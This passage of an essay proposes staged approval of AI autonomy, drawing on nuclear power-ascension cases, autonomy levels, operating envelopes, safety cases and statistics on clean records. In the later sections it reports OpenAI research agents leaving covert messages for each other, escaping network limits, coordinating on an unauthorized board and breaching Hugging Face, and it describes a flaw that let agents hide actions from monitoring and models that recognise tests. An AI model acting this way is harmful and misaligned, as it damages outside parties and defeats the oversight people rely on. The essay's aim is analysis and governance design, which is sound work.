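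According to *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power* (Manoly, 2006), Entergy could raise the power by no more than 16 megawatts an hour and had to compare dryer data with set limits every hour. It held the power steady for 4 hours after each rise of 2.5 percent, and for 96 hours after each rise of 5 percent so that NRC staff could review its analysis.

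Sensors on the steam pipes picked up the vibrations, and engineers used these readings to calculate the stress in the dryer. The upper limit came from an industry fatigue standard of 13,600 pounds per square inch, and Entergy had to reduce power if the stress reached that limit. At 80 percent of the limit, Entergy had to stop raising power and justify going further.

| Date in 2006 | Power, as a share of the original | What happened |
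|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 100 percent | Entergy begins to raise the power |
| March 5 | 105 percent | The readings reach the lower limit, and Entergy stops |
| March 31 | 105 percent | NRC staff do not object to going up to 110 percent |
| April 6 | 112.5 percent | The readings reach the lower limit again, and Entergy stops |
| April 21 | 112.5 percent | NRC staff do not object to going up to 115 percent |

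Both times, Entergy's justification included new limits. At 105 percent, it improved its instruments and its model, which reduced the uncertainty and allowed it to accept higher readings. At 112.5 percent, as Manoly explains in a second memo with the same title, Entergy increased the model's uncertainty from 15 to 25 percent. This lowered the limits in general, but the new limits allowed higher peaks at the frequencies where the strong vibrations had appeared.

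The staff had reasons to accept the new limit, even though changing a limit after reaching it looks bad. At 112.5 percent power, the main calculation put the stress at the dryer's weakest point at 2,688 psi, and a separate calculation for other flow effects gave 599 psi. Even if the vibrations rose to the new upper limit, the projected stress would be 9,514 psi, still 30 percent below the fatigue standard. The staff also had experts from Argonne National Laboratory to help check the work. In the first memo, the equivalent projected stress was 9,866 psi, which Manoly puts at about 40 percent below the standard. It is 27 percent below, a smaller margin than stated, but this does not overturn the conclusion.

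Entergy had promised not to increase power if the NRC staff found a safety concern, so each step required only the staff's statement that it "did not object" rather than another license amendment. This gave the NRC more influence than it has over an ordinary startup test.

A 96-hour pause still can't show what months of vibration will do. Quad Cities 2 had run for about six months at up to 117 percent of its original power before an outage during which the NRC was reviewing new cracks in its dryer. For damage that builds up slowly, the staff had to rely on the stress calculation and on experience from the other plant.

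Companies also try to avoid some tests during an uprate. For Browns Ferry 2 and 3 in Alabama, TVA's *Response to NRC's Request for Additional Information Related to Technical Specifications* (2005) proposes steps of 5 percent or less and an evaluation before each new one. But TVA wanted to skip the most severe tests, such as a sudden turbine trip at high power. It argued that analysis, together with tests of the modified equipment, would be enough. The NRC staff had asked for a fuller justification. Raising power in small steps does not settle whether these tests can be skipped, because a plant can run smoothly at every level and still respond badly to a sudden shutdown.

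### Where the regulator releases the steps itself

Finland, France and Canada have required the regulator to release more of the hold points. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland and Flamanville 3 in France are new reactors of the same type, the EPR. Darlington 2 in Canada is an older reactor that its owner, Ontario Power Generation, rebuilt and restarted. The regulators are STUK in Finland, ASN in France (ASNR since 2025) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC).

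| Reactor and step | Evidence | Who releases it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3: load fuel | Tests of the plant without fuel | STUK | March 2021 |
| Olkiluoto 3: first criticality and low-power tests | New tests with fuel in the core | STUK | December 16, 2021 |
| Olkiluoto 3: above 5 percent | Low-power tests | STUK | By March 2022 |
| Olkiluoto 3: above 30 percent | Tests up to 30 percent | STUK | By August 2022 |
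| Olkiluoto 3: above 60 percent | Tests up to 60 percent | STUK | By September 2022 |
| Flamanville 3: commissioning, including fuel loading | Review of the owner's application | ASN | May 7, 2024 |
| Flamanville 3: first criticality | Test results since commissioning approval, plus inspections | ASN | September 2024 |
| Flamanville 3: above 25 percent | The owner's submission and spot checks up to 25 percent | ASNR | 2025 |
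| Flamanville 3: above 80 percent | The owner's submission and spot checks from 25 to 80 percent | ASNR | December 12, 2025 |
| Darlington 2: load fuel, leave the guaranteed shutdown state, pass 1 percent, pass 35 percent | The owner's reports that it has finished the work and tests for each step, checked by CNSC staff | A senior official authorized by the CNSC | All by June 2020 |

In a guaranteed shutdown state, the operators have added enough neutron absorber, or taken equivalent measures, to ensure that the reactor cannot become critical. Leaving this state makes criticality possible, so it is a natural point for a separate decision.

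TVO, the owner of Olkiluoto 3, spread a great deal of testing across the Finnish steps. The reactor became critical on December 21, 2021, five days after STUK gave permission, and TVO connected it to the grid the following March. World Nuclear News' *TVO eyes extended, expanded use of Olkiluoto units* counts some 3,300 tests and more than 9,000 test reports before commercial operation. STUK gave permission for first criticality while some issues were still open, listed them, and checked that TVO had dealt with them before the reactor started, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO cleared to start up OL3 reactor*.

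In an article reposted by Seoul National University, STUK's project manager, Essi Vanhanen, said the step above 60 percent was allowed because the reactor had run safely so far and could continue according to plan. The plant reached full power on September 30, 2022 (Framatome, 2022). TVO had expected regular production to begin in June 2022 (*The Olkiluoto 3 plant unit has been granted permission for startup*, 2021), but it began in April 2023.

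The French decisions are short. ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025) takes only a few lines to explain why the regulator let Flamanville 3 go above 80 percent power. The regulator had found the material from the owner, EDF, satisfactory and had carried out its own spot checks since the 25 percent stage. Nuclear Engineering International's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* adds that the regulator had analyzed the significant events EDF reported and followed up the corrections. The reactor reached full power two days after the decision.

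Besides being a test stage, 80 percent power at Flamanville was a limit EDF had been using to compensate for an issue connected with the reactor's temperature control. In April 2025, EDF applied separately to remove that limit (ASNR's *CODEP DCN 2025 028804* (2025)). When a test stage and an unsolved problem share a threshold, the regulator should decide on them separately, as ASNR did. Otherwise, good test results could lead it to lift a limit that exists for another reason.

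In Finland and France, the company must wait for the regulator's approval even when every result is good, whereas an American operator can usually continue unless somebody stops it. The startups at Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Watts Bar all reached full power without a serious nuclear accident, so we can't tell from them which arrangement is safer. Outside approval adds little when a pump simply delivers the agreed flow. It is probably worth most when the company has to interpret a doubtful result or wants to change a limit, as at Vermont Yankee. Because the company loses income every day it waits, somebody without that loss should check its reasoning.

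### Fermi 1 and Diablo Canyon: what low power did not reveal

Fermi 1 was the fast breeder reactor near Detroit whose construction permit the Supreme Court upheld in 1961. It first went critical in 1963 and spent more than two years in tests at no more than 1 megawatt of heat. In December 1965 the company received a license for higher power and began to raise it in steps.

On October 5, 1966, while operators were raising the reactor's power, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the vessel and blocked the flow of liquid sodium to some of the fuel. Two of the 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. The builders had added such plates late in the project as a safety measure. Radiation alarms sounded, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand. It was producing only about 30 of the 200 megawatts allowed for its first core. No abnormal amount of radioactivity escaped the plant. The company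 needed almost four years to find the cause, clean up and restart.

Two years at very low power had given the company no warning of this. The loose plate was a mechanical fault that did not grow gradually with power, so extrapolating from earlier measurements would not have predicted it. Raising power in steps probably did limit the damage, because at low power the blocked fuel produced less heat than it would have at 200 megawatts, and the young core held fewer radioactive waste products.

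Diablo Canyon in California had a problem that low-power testing could not have exposed. In September 1981 the NRC gave Pacific Gas and Electric a license to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5 percent power. Within days, the company found that engineers had used a drawing of the wrong unit when they calculated how some equipment supports would withstand an earthquake. The two units were partly mirror images, so the calculated loads were in the wrong places. In November, before the company had loaded any fuel, the NRC suspended the license and required an independent check of the design, which found more errors. The company loaded fuel two years later and received a full-power license in November 1984.

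No startup test, at 5 percent power or at full power, would have shown whether those supports could survive a major earthquake. People found the error by comparing drawings with calculations. The low-power limit would still have reduced the harm if an earthquake had struck during testing, so the NRC needed both the design review and the stepped increases in power.

### Why power is a good thing to raise in steps

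Reactor power is a single quantity that operators can measure both by counting neutrons and by calculating the heat carried away. The company and the regulator mean the same thing by "25 percent," and the automatic shutdown can enforce that limit.

The hazard also rises with power, at least in a stable design with a new core. Operators had lowered the Chernobyl reactor to about 6 percent power for a test when it ran out of control in 1986. Its design was unstable at low power and its fuel had been in use for a long time, so a serious accident was possible even at low power.

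Finally, the same well-tested physics applies at every power level, so engineers can calculate how temperatures and safety margins should change between 50 and 75 percent, then compare the calculation with measurements at 75 percent. If the two disagree, the engineers learn that their model is wrong before relying on it at full power.

Power should rise in smaller steps when engineers are less able to predict the effects of the next step. The vibrations at Vermont Yankee depended on resonance, in which steam flowing at a particular speed can shake the pipes and the dryer much more strongly than slightly slower steam would. Good results at one power level were therefore a weaker guide to the next, so Entergy paused after every 2.5 percent increase and compared its data with the limits every hour. A new reactor, by contrast, may go 25 percent between its main test levels.

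## How to define the steps for an AI system

No instrument measures an AI system's autonomy the way neutron counters measure a reactor's power. A body that wanted to approve autonomy in steps would first have to decide what it was approving, and then what counted as one step.

### The model, the system or the setting

The body could approve a model by itself, a model with its tools and instructions, or that combination in one setting. Approving only the model would take the fewest reviews, because one would serve every company that uses it. Some dangers also come from the model itself, such as skill at breaking into computers. But a model's weights don't determine whether it may send money. The same model can draft payments at one company and send them at another that has connected it to a bank account.

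An approval that covers an agent's tools and instructions determines what the agent can do, but not how much harm its mistakes would cause. Suppose two companies buy identical payments agents. The first company pays only suppliers on a fixed list, and two employees must sign any change to it. The second company accepts new bank details by email. A forged invoice would probably fail at the first company and succeed at the second, so the approval should also specify the setting in which the agent will work.

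*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that an outside body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and operating environment. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a different environment, the certificate may no longer hold.

They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for instructions has more agency and less autonomy. A licensing body that looked only at autonomy would treat the calculator agent as the greater concern, even though it can do less.

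The drawback of approving each setting is that it requires many reviews. The body could review each model once and let later applications refer to that review, as a combined license can refer to a reactor design that the NRC has already approved. Each later review would cover only the local tools, limits and people.

### Levels based on what the user does

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that is left for the user. The last column applies them to the payments agent.

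| Level | User's role | What the user does | The payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The clerk processes an invoice and asks the agent to find the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk and the agent divide the invoices between them |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, but may be unable to take over directly | The agent plans the week's payments and asks the clerk which suppliers matter most |
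| 4 | Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a signature for something important | The agent prepares everything and asks the clerk to approve certain payments |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent pays every invoice |

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an autonomy case, which is evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. Feng and colleagues would accept a government agency, a nonprofit or a company as the issuer. An autonomy case can support a safety case, though it does not itself show that the agent is safe. For example, evidence that an agent always consults its user before acting could help show that it is safe enough for risky work.

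The levels are too coarse to serve as the steps of an approval. When the clerk checks every draft, the payments agent is arguably already at level 4, because the clerk's only job is to approve. It would stay at level 4 if the company let it send payments of up to €500 by itself, or raised that limit to €50,000. The company could therefore hand over nearly all of its payments to the agent without needing a new certificate.

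The definition of a user also has a gap, because a user can be another AI system. A level 4 certificate therefore does not guarantee that a person approves anything. An approval meant to keep people involved has to specify that the approver is a person.

Feng and colleagues list several open questions about level 4. They ask how to keep users from approving actions without reading them, how to stop a badly behaved agent from exploiting this, and how an agent can reliably recognize which actions are important enough to need approval. A regulator can avoid part of this last problem by enforcing the limit outside the agent. If the bank rejects any payment above €500 that lacks the clerk's signature, the agent doesn't need to recognize that a large payment is important.

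Finding an agent's level by experiment is also difficult. Feng and colleagues suggest that the agent first attempt a set of tasks without help. If it reaches an agreed success rate, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a user helps a little more in each round until it succeeds, and the kind of help determines the level. This measures how much help the agent needs to do the work well. An agent that confidently sends wrong payments would fail the first round and might get a lower level, even though it consulted no one.

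### A scale for how much of the work AI does

A second scale comes from _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The paper divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one. At 0, AI plays no part. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. At 5, it works with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective.

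In September 2026, Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, one of the measures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and put 26 percent of its AI research and development at level 4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work was at level 5.

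Level 4 means different things on the two scales. A programmer who redirects an agent several times a day may be working at Epoch AI's level 4, but by the standards of Feng and colleagues is closer to a consultant, at level 3. Epoch AI's scale describes how people and AI actually divided a task, whereas a certificate limits how one agent may behave, whatever share of the work it does.

Only the second of these can serve as a permission, but an index of actual work would still be useful to a regulator. It could reveal a handover that nobody formally decided on, as when the clerk stops reading the drafts. Outsiders would need to check the numbers. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

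In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, and much of that evidence allowed several interpretations. If even outsiders with unusual access can't measure this clearly, a regulator should not make an approval depend on a single percentage for how much AI speeds up research.

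### What an operating envelope has to fix

An operating envelope is the set of limits within which an approval holds. For the payments agent, it might look like this:

| Dimension | Limit | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Pay invoices that match an existing order | The company also lets the agent grant refunds |
| Tools | Read orders and submit payments, with no power to change bank details | The agent can redirect money to a new account |
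| Money | €500 per payment | One error can cost any amount |
| Copies | One, with no contact with other agents | The same flaw operates in several places at once |
| Running time | Office hours | Errors accumulate over a weekend |
| Human checks | A clerk reviews the day's payments every evening | Reviews become rarer as the volume grows |

These limits have to be considered together. The most that the agent could misdirect before anyone looks is

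*largest payment × payments per copy per day × number of copies × days between reviews.*

For the original agent, with one copy and a daily review, this is still €100,000. If the company runs five equally busy copies and the clerk reviews their work every five working days instead of daily, the amount rises to €2.5 million. The agent's reach has grown 25 times, although the €500 limit and the autonomy level haven't changed.

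This is a worst case, since it assumes that every payment is wrong. But five copies of one model have the same weaknesses, unlike five clerks, so a fraudster who finds an invoice that fools one copy can send it to all of them.

A limit on total payments would help. The bank could stop payments from all copies once their combined total reaches €20,000, until a clerk has reviewed them. This is about as close as the example gets to a reactor's limit in megawatts, because one number covers several dimensions and someone outside the agent can enforce it. It would not limit harm that doesn't involve a payment, such as sending one supplier's prices to another.

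An autonomy level doesn't measure how many agents are running or how much of their work people review, and Anthropic's own figures show why both matter. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring program checked every action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second program examined the agents' activity afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reached a person. People also supervise the agents in their ordinary work, so these 50 are not the only human checks. But if the number of agents doubled, the 26 percent could stay the same while people had to review more cases or saw a smaller share of them.

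A handover step loosens one or more limits in the envelope. It is usually better to loosen one at a time. If the company raises the payment limit and adds a tool in the same week, and errors then increase, nobody will know which change to undo. Some changes only make sense together, though. Allowing the agent to pay foreign suppliers is pointless unless it can also use a currency-conversion tool.

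### Trusting an AI system and letting it decide

A company that loosens these limits may be making a trust handoff or a decision handoff. A trust handoff puts AI systems in a position where they could do serious harm if they misbehaved, so people have to rely on them not to. A decision handoff lets the systems make the decisions, either officially or because the person in charge accepts whatever they recommend.

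A company can rely on an AI agent's honesty without letting it make decisions, and the reverse is also possible. If a clerk approves every payment but the agent has a password that can change suppliers' bank details, the company still makes the decisions but relies on the agent to be honest. If the agent chooses which invoices to pay, but the bank pays only accounts on a fixed list and stops at a set total, the agent makes the decisions and the company relies very little on its honesty. An honest agent can also decide badly. It might follow every instruction and report everything accurately, yet pay suppliers so early that the company runs short of money for wages.

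It is hard to say what counts as a trust handoff. The employees of almost any company could ruin it if they acted together, but we don't normally describe hiring them as handing over power. People may also hand over trust without deciding to, because a more capable model can do more damage with the same access. For each step, the body should therefore ask which decisions the agent will make and what it could do with its access if it stopped following instructions. The envelope specifies the decisions, but somebody has to examine passwords and permissions that the agent has no reason to use to find out what else it could do.

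*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes how far such handovers could go. Redwood uses "control" for safeguards that would work even if an AI system were trying to defeat them. With full control, people treat the system as if it might be hostile. In full deference, they no longer have control and rely on AI systems for everything, including building safer successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions.

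Under partial deference, which falls between these extremes, people might keep weak controls and defer to AI in areas where its work is hard to check, while doing the work themselves in other areas. They could also defer completely on certain tasks and keep control over the rest, which Redwood Research expects to matter well before full deference.

Deference on particular tasks suits staged approval best, because each task can have its own operating limits and the body can refuse one without affecting the others. Partial deference is harder to approve because people most want to defer in areas where they can't tell good work from bad, and a clean record there is weak evidence of good work. The body could still approve how the controls work in the remaining areas.

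Such a procedure mostly cannot govern full deference. The body could decide whether to allow it to begin, but after that AI systems would design their own successors and handle the dangers, and no person could check a later step well enough to refuse it. Redwood Research would ideally want enough time at each phase and something like safety cases before further increases in capability, but it considers this unlikely, and its advice is largely for people who are short of time.

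### Why the first approval has to come before testing

A regulator can wait until fuel loading to make its first decision on operating a reactor, but an AI system may be able to harm outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a series of warnings before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert.

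| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents in a shared software store |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet in a way that OpenAI did not intend |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call decide that the evaluation can go on |
| July 5–8 | After an outage, OpenAI removes exposed passwords and rebuilds the store, but agents soon reach the internet and exchange messages again |
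| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation runs and to connect its agents with the breach |

*OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research investigated separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) also describes a multi-day attack that the agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board.

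The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Approval before release would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, and this model would never have needed it. Approval before the cybersecurity evaluations would still have come after the first unauthorized messages, which appeared during training. Developers of the most capable models must therefore get the first approval before a model begins to act with tools, including in training.

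Moving the approval earlier would not have been enough, because the limits were already strict on paper. In many of the training environments, the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact each other. A body that trusted the plan would have approved it. Feng and colleagues suggest that even a level 5 agent may be justifiable in a closed environment, but a developer has to prove that the environment is closed, as it does any other claim about the system.

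The approval would also need a rule for stopping. An internal OpenAI team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July 5 security incident did not know how important the messages were. If the approval had required OpenAI to stop and inform the outside body whenever an agent left its envelope, and the team had recognized and reported what it saw, the work would probably have paused in May, about six weeks before the breach.

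Collaboration between agents and time spent on a problem were two other dimensions of the envelope that mattered. The agents were supposed to work separately, so a review of any single agent would have underestimated what they could do by pooling their discoveries. They also worked on problems for a very long time. The evaluation, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A limit on effort, with an accepted way to report failure, might have ended many runs before they spread to other companies' computers.

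Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had hacked real systems in tests before release. But in the OpenAI evaluations, the models had to exploit software and had weaker safeguards than the company's public products. Those results don't show that a company endangers strangers by testing whether an agent can draft invoices. For an accounts department, the first approval could come much later, when the company wants to connect the agent to its bank.

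### Whether the company can go back

A step is much less dangerous if the company can return to the previous one, which requires a shutdown that works. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports that two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to remain able to shut down or slow their models.

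Shutting down an agent stops it from taking new actions, but the effects of its earlier actions can continue, much as a reactor core still needs cooling after the chain reaction ends. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company replaced the affected passwords and access tokens, hired outside investigators and went to law enforcement. Axios reports that a different model, in a separate test at OpenAI, found security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator login. The body should therefore ask for a list of what an agent could leave behind, such as copied data, open accounts or changed settings, and who would clean it up.

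The company also needs people who can still do the job. If the clerk hasn't processed an invoice by hand for two years, or no longer works there, the company can switch off the agent but can't easily replace it. The approval could require people to process a small share of the invoices without the agent. This makes the agent less profitable, and companies will be tempted to drop the practice when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

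Dependence can make withdrawal impractical even when the shutdown works and people have kept their skills. Suppose that faster payments let the company take on three times as many suppliers. Its clerks could handle the old number but not the new one, so hundreds of small firms would go unpaid if the agent stopped. Keeping a somewhat faulty agent might then do less harm than withdrawing it. The regulator would have the same problem as with a finished reactor, but with pressure from suppliers as well as investors.

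A company can test whether a step is reversible by practicing the reversal. Before asking for wider operating limits, it could run the system for a week under the limits that applied before the last step and record the delays and costs, much as the operators at Watts Bar deliberately tripped their reactor. If the company can't operate that way for a week, the last step was less reversible than it seemed.

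A full handover to AI systems is the extreme case, and there is a strong argument that nobody could reverse it. If AI systems build their own successors and run the computers they depend on, and people can't judge their work, then shutting them down requires their cooperation. People would also lose practice at doing the work themselves, and anyone who went back to human work would fall behind competitors who kept using AI.

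Redwood Research's partial answer is that the systems should remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from a group of people or a human-run institution, and should keep long-term choices open for humans. The first systems need not be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. Redwood Research tentatively estimates a chance of more than 90 percent that the systems would manage the risks if they got a good start, even with only about a month's lead.

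That estimate depends on much of what a regulator would want to establish. Redwood Research mostly assumes that others have already dealt with the possibility that the first systems secretly work against people or behave differently when tested. It is also unsure whether such a self-improving process exists. Corrigibility would make a handover reversible in principle, but if the systems lacked it, people would find out when they tried to take back control and failed.

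Another reply is that the step is irreversible but waiting could be worse, for example if a rival is about to build a more dangerous system. This may be true in an emergency, but it is a reason to take a risk, not evidence that the system is safe. A body that approves handover steps should separate the emergency reasons from the evidence of safety in its written decision, so that nobody later cites an emergency decision as proof that a similar system met the ordinary standard.

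## What evidence should justify each step

A company that wants approval for a handover step will usually point out that the system has worked for months without anything bad happening. One can calculate how strong this evidence is, but it is rarely enough by itself. The step will put the system in new situations, so the company has to explain why good results in the old ones still count. A safety case is the usual way to present that explanation.

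### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim that the developer wants to prove, and the scope sets the conditions under which it holds. The argument explains why the claim is true, and the evidence supports the argument. A short case for letting the payments agent send up to €500 by itself might contain this:

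| Part | Payments agent |
|---|---|
| Scope | One copy, invoices that match an order, at most €500 per payment, a clerk who reviews the day's payments every evening |
| Claim | Forged invoices will cost the company less than €10,000 a year |
| Argument | Few forged invoices arrive, the agent recognizes many of them, and the bank enforces the €500 limit on the rest |
| Evidence | The number of forged invoices in past years, tests with forged invoices, a test of the bank's limit |

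The evidence is hard to judge without the argument. If the agent rejects 30 forged test invoices, the company still has to explain why a real fraudster's invoice would resemble them, and to do so in writing so that a reviewer can challenge the explanation. The system counts as unsafe until the reviewer accepts the argument, which fits a procedure that refuses permission by default.

Buhl and colleagues also sketch a case for a general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use. In it, the developer claims that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million a year, because the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. Experts name the abilities that would make it dangerous, and tests show that it lacks them. The case allows a margin for improvements after release, such as a year of better prompts and tools, and the developer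 must write a new case once those improvements use up the margin. Buhl and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim it would be sufficient.

The company can't justify most handover steps by arguing that the agent is unable to do harm, because it wants the agent to be able to send money. For more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that effective safeguards are in place or that the system won't use its abilities to do harm, both of which are harder to prove than inability.

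Under one proposal, the developer would write a safety case, an independent party would review it, and a board of directors or a regulator would then decide. A regulator could use the safety case to judge whether the developer meets safety requirements, while leaving the choice of methods to the developer. The developer would have to show that it followed its own safety policy and explain why following that policy keeps the risk acceptable.

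This flexibility is useful when the technology changes quickly, but it also lets developers choose the evidence that makes them look best, so reviewers have to notice what is missing. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety-case methods for AI are at an early stage, that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that regulators and developers still need people who can review the cases. They recommend that governments encourage companies to write safety cases and consider using them in future regulation.

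Even in older industries, there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, while critics warn that a bad case can create false confidence.

### What AI developers leave out

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the established method with the version AI researchers have adopted since 2024, and find that the AI version lacks much of it.

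The largest gap in the evidence is the period before the final tests. Most AI safety cases start with the finished model and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test an engine by firing birds at it, but their safety case also depends on the choices they made from the first design onward. For an AI model, these choices include changing its training to limit what it can do with chemical or biological weapons, or rejecting a design whose reasoning people can't follow.

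A safety case in the older industries also depends on a risk assessment. Engineers list the hazards, estimate the risk from each, decide how to control it, set an acceptable level of risk and keep monitoring. Without a list of hazards, an AI developer can test thoroughly for some dangers and overlook others.

Sometimes the argument linking the evidence to the claim is missing. Feakins and colleagues cite a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence would be enough.

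A case with these gaps can become what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that confirms a decision somebody has already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. They add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in other industries, and that this justification fails if the AI version leaves out those industries' techniques. The paper does not show that adding the missing techniques would make AI safety cases reliable, since the older industries mostly applied them to machines that their designers understood.

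Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case by phase, for example by writing a separate one for a model's early training, because early choices affect everything later. Approval can still happen in stages, since several decisions can rest on one case. A reactor company writes a preliminary safety analysis report and later develops the same analysis into the final report. An AI developer could likewise open one safety case before training and amend it for each handover step, marking every change. The marked changes would show if a danger named in the first version had been dropped from a later one.

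### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same probability *p* of making a severe error in every decision. A severe error is one that causes the kind of harm the approval was meant to prevent, such as paying a forged invoice. The probability that one decision avoids a severe error is 1 − *p*, so if decisions are independent, the probability that *n* in a row all avoid one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

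If *p* is large, a long clean record is very unlikely. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which the record would have had only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The result is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would produce a record this clean less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the agent is safe also depends on what we had reason to believe before we saw the record, so the bound does not mean that the agent is 95 percent likely to be safe.

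| Severe error rate to rule out | Clean decisions needed | Time for the payments agent at 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | About 300 | 1.5 working days |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 15 working days |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 150 working days |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 6 years |

A single severe error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need roughly 47,000 decisions to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. The company should not be able to restart the count after each error, because with enough attempts even a bad agent will produce 30,000 clean decisions by luck.

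At 50,000 payments a year, a rate of 1 in 10,000 allows five severe errors a year. To show that they happen less than once in ten years, the company needs 30 years without one, because the error-free period has to be about three times as long as the interval it wants to prove. The claim in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, less than one chance in ten million a year, would take about 30 million years to prove this way.

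A clean record can support a step when errors happen often enough to measure and the company can survive a few of them. For rare disasters, the record is almost worthless as proof, so the case for the step has to rest on limits, safeguards and an understanding of the system.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, that future cases will be of the same kind, and that somebody notices every error.

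A record of many decisions can contain fewer independent cases. Suppose the 30,000 payments went to 300 suppliers, each of which always uses the same form, and the agent handles a given form either always correctly or always wrongly. The record then contains only 300 independent cases. It rules out errors with more than about 1 percent of suppliers, a much weaker result than 1 in 10,000.

Running more copies doesn't solve this. A hundred copies can process 30,000 invoices in a day or two, but they share the same faults, and none will have handled the end of the financial year or a change in tax rules. Their errors may also happen together. An average error rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean five separate mistakes over a year, or many in one morning if every copy accepts the same forged form.

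The second assumption fails almost by definition, because a handover step gives the agent new cases. A record of payments up to €500 doesn't show how the agent would handle a €3,000 invoice if the company raised the limit to €5,000. The company can partly fix this by having the agent keep drafting the larger payments while a clerk decides on them, and counting how often the drafts are wrong. This gives it a record on larger payments before the step, but doesn't show how fraudsters will react to the higher limit.

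Whether somebody notices an error depends on who is looking and for how long. If the clerk finds only half of all severe errors, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. The company can measure the share she finds by secretly adding known mistakes to her pile. If she catches 80 out of 100, then 30,000 decisions in which she found no severe errors provide about as much evidence as 24,000 checked perfectly. Recent payments should not count until suppliers have had time to complain.

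Automatic monitoring can have the same blind spots on a larger scale. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A log that shows no bad actions is weak evidence that agents behaved well if they could have kept actions out of it.

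### Tests that a model can recognize

Much of the evidence will come from tests, because a company can't wait for a real fraud to find out how an agent handles one. But models may recognize tests and behave differently in real use, as David Robinson warned.

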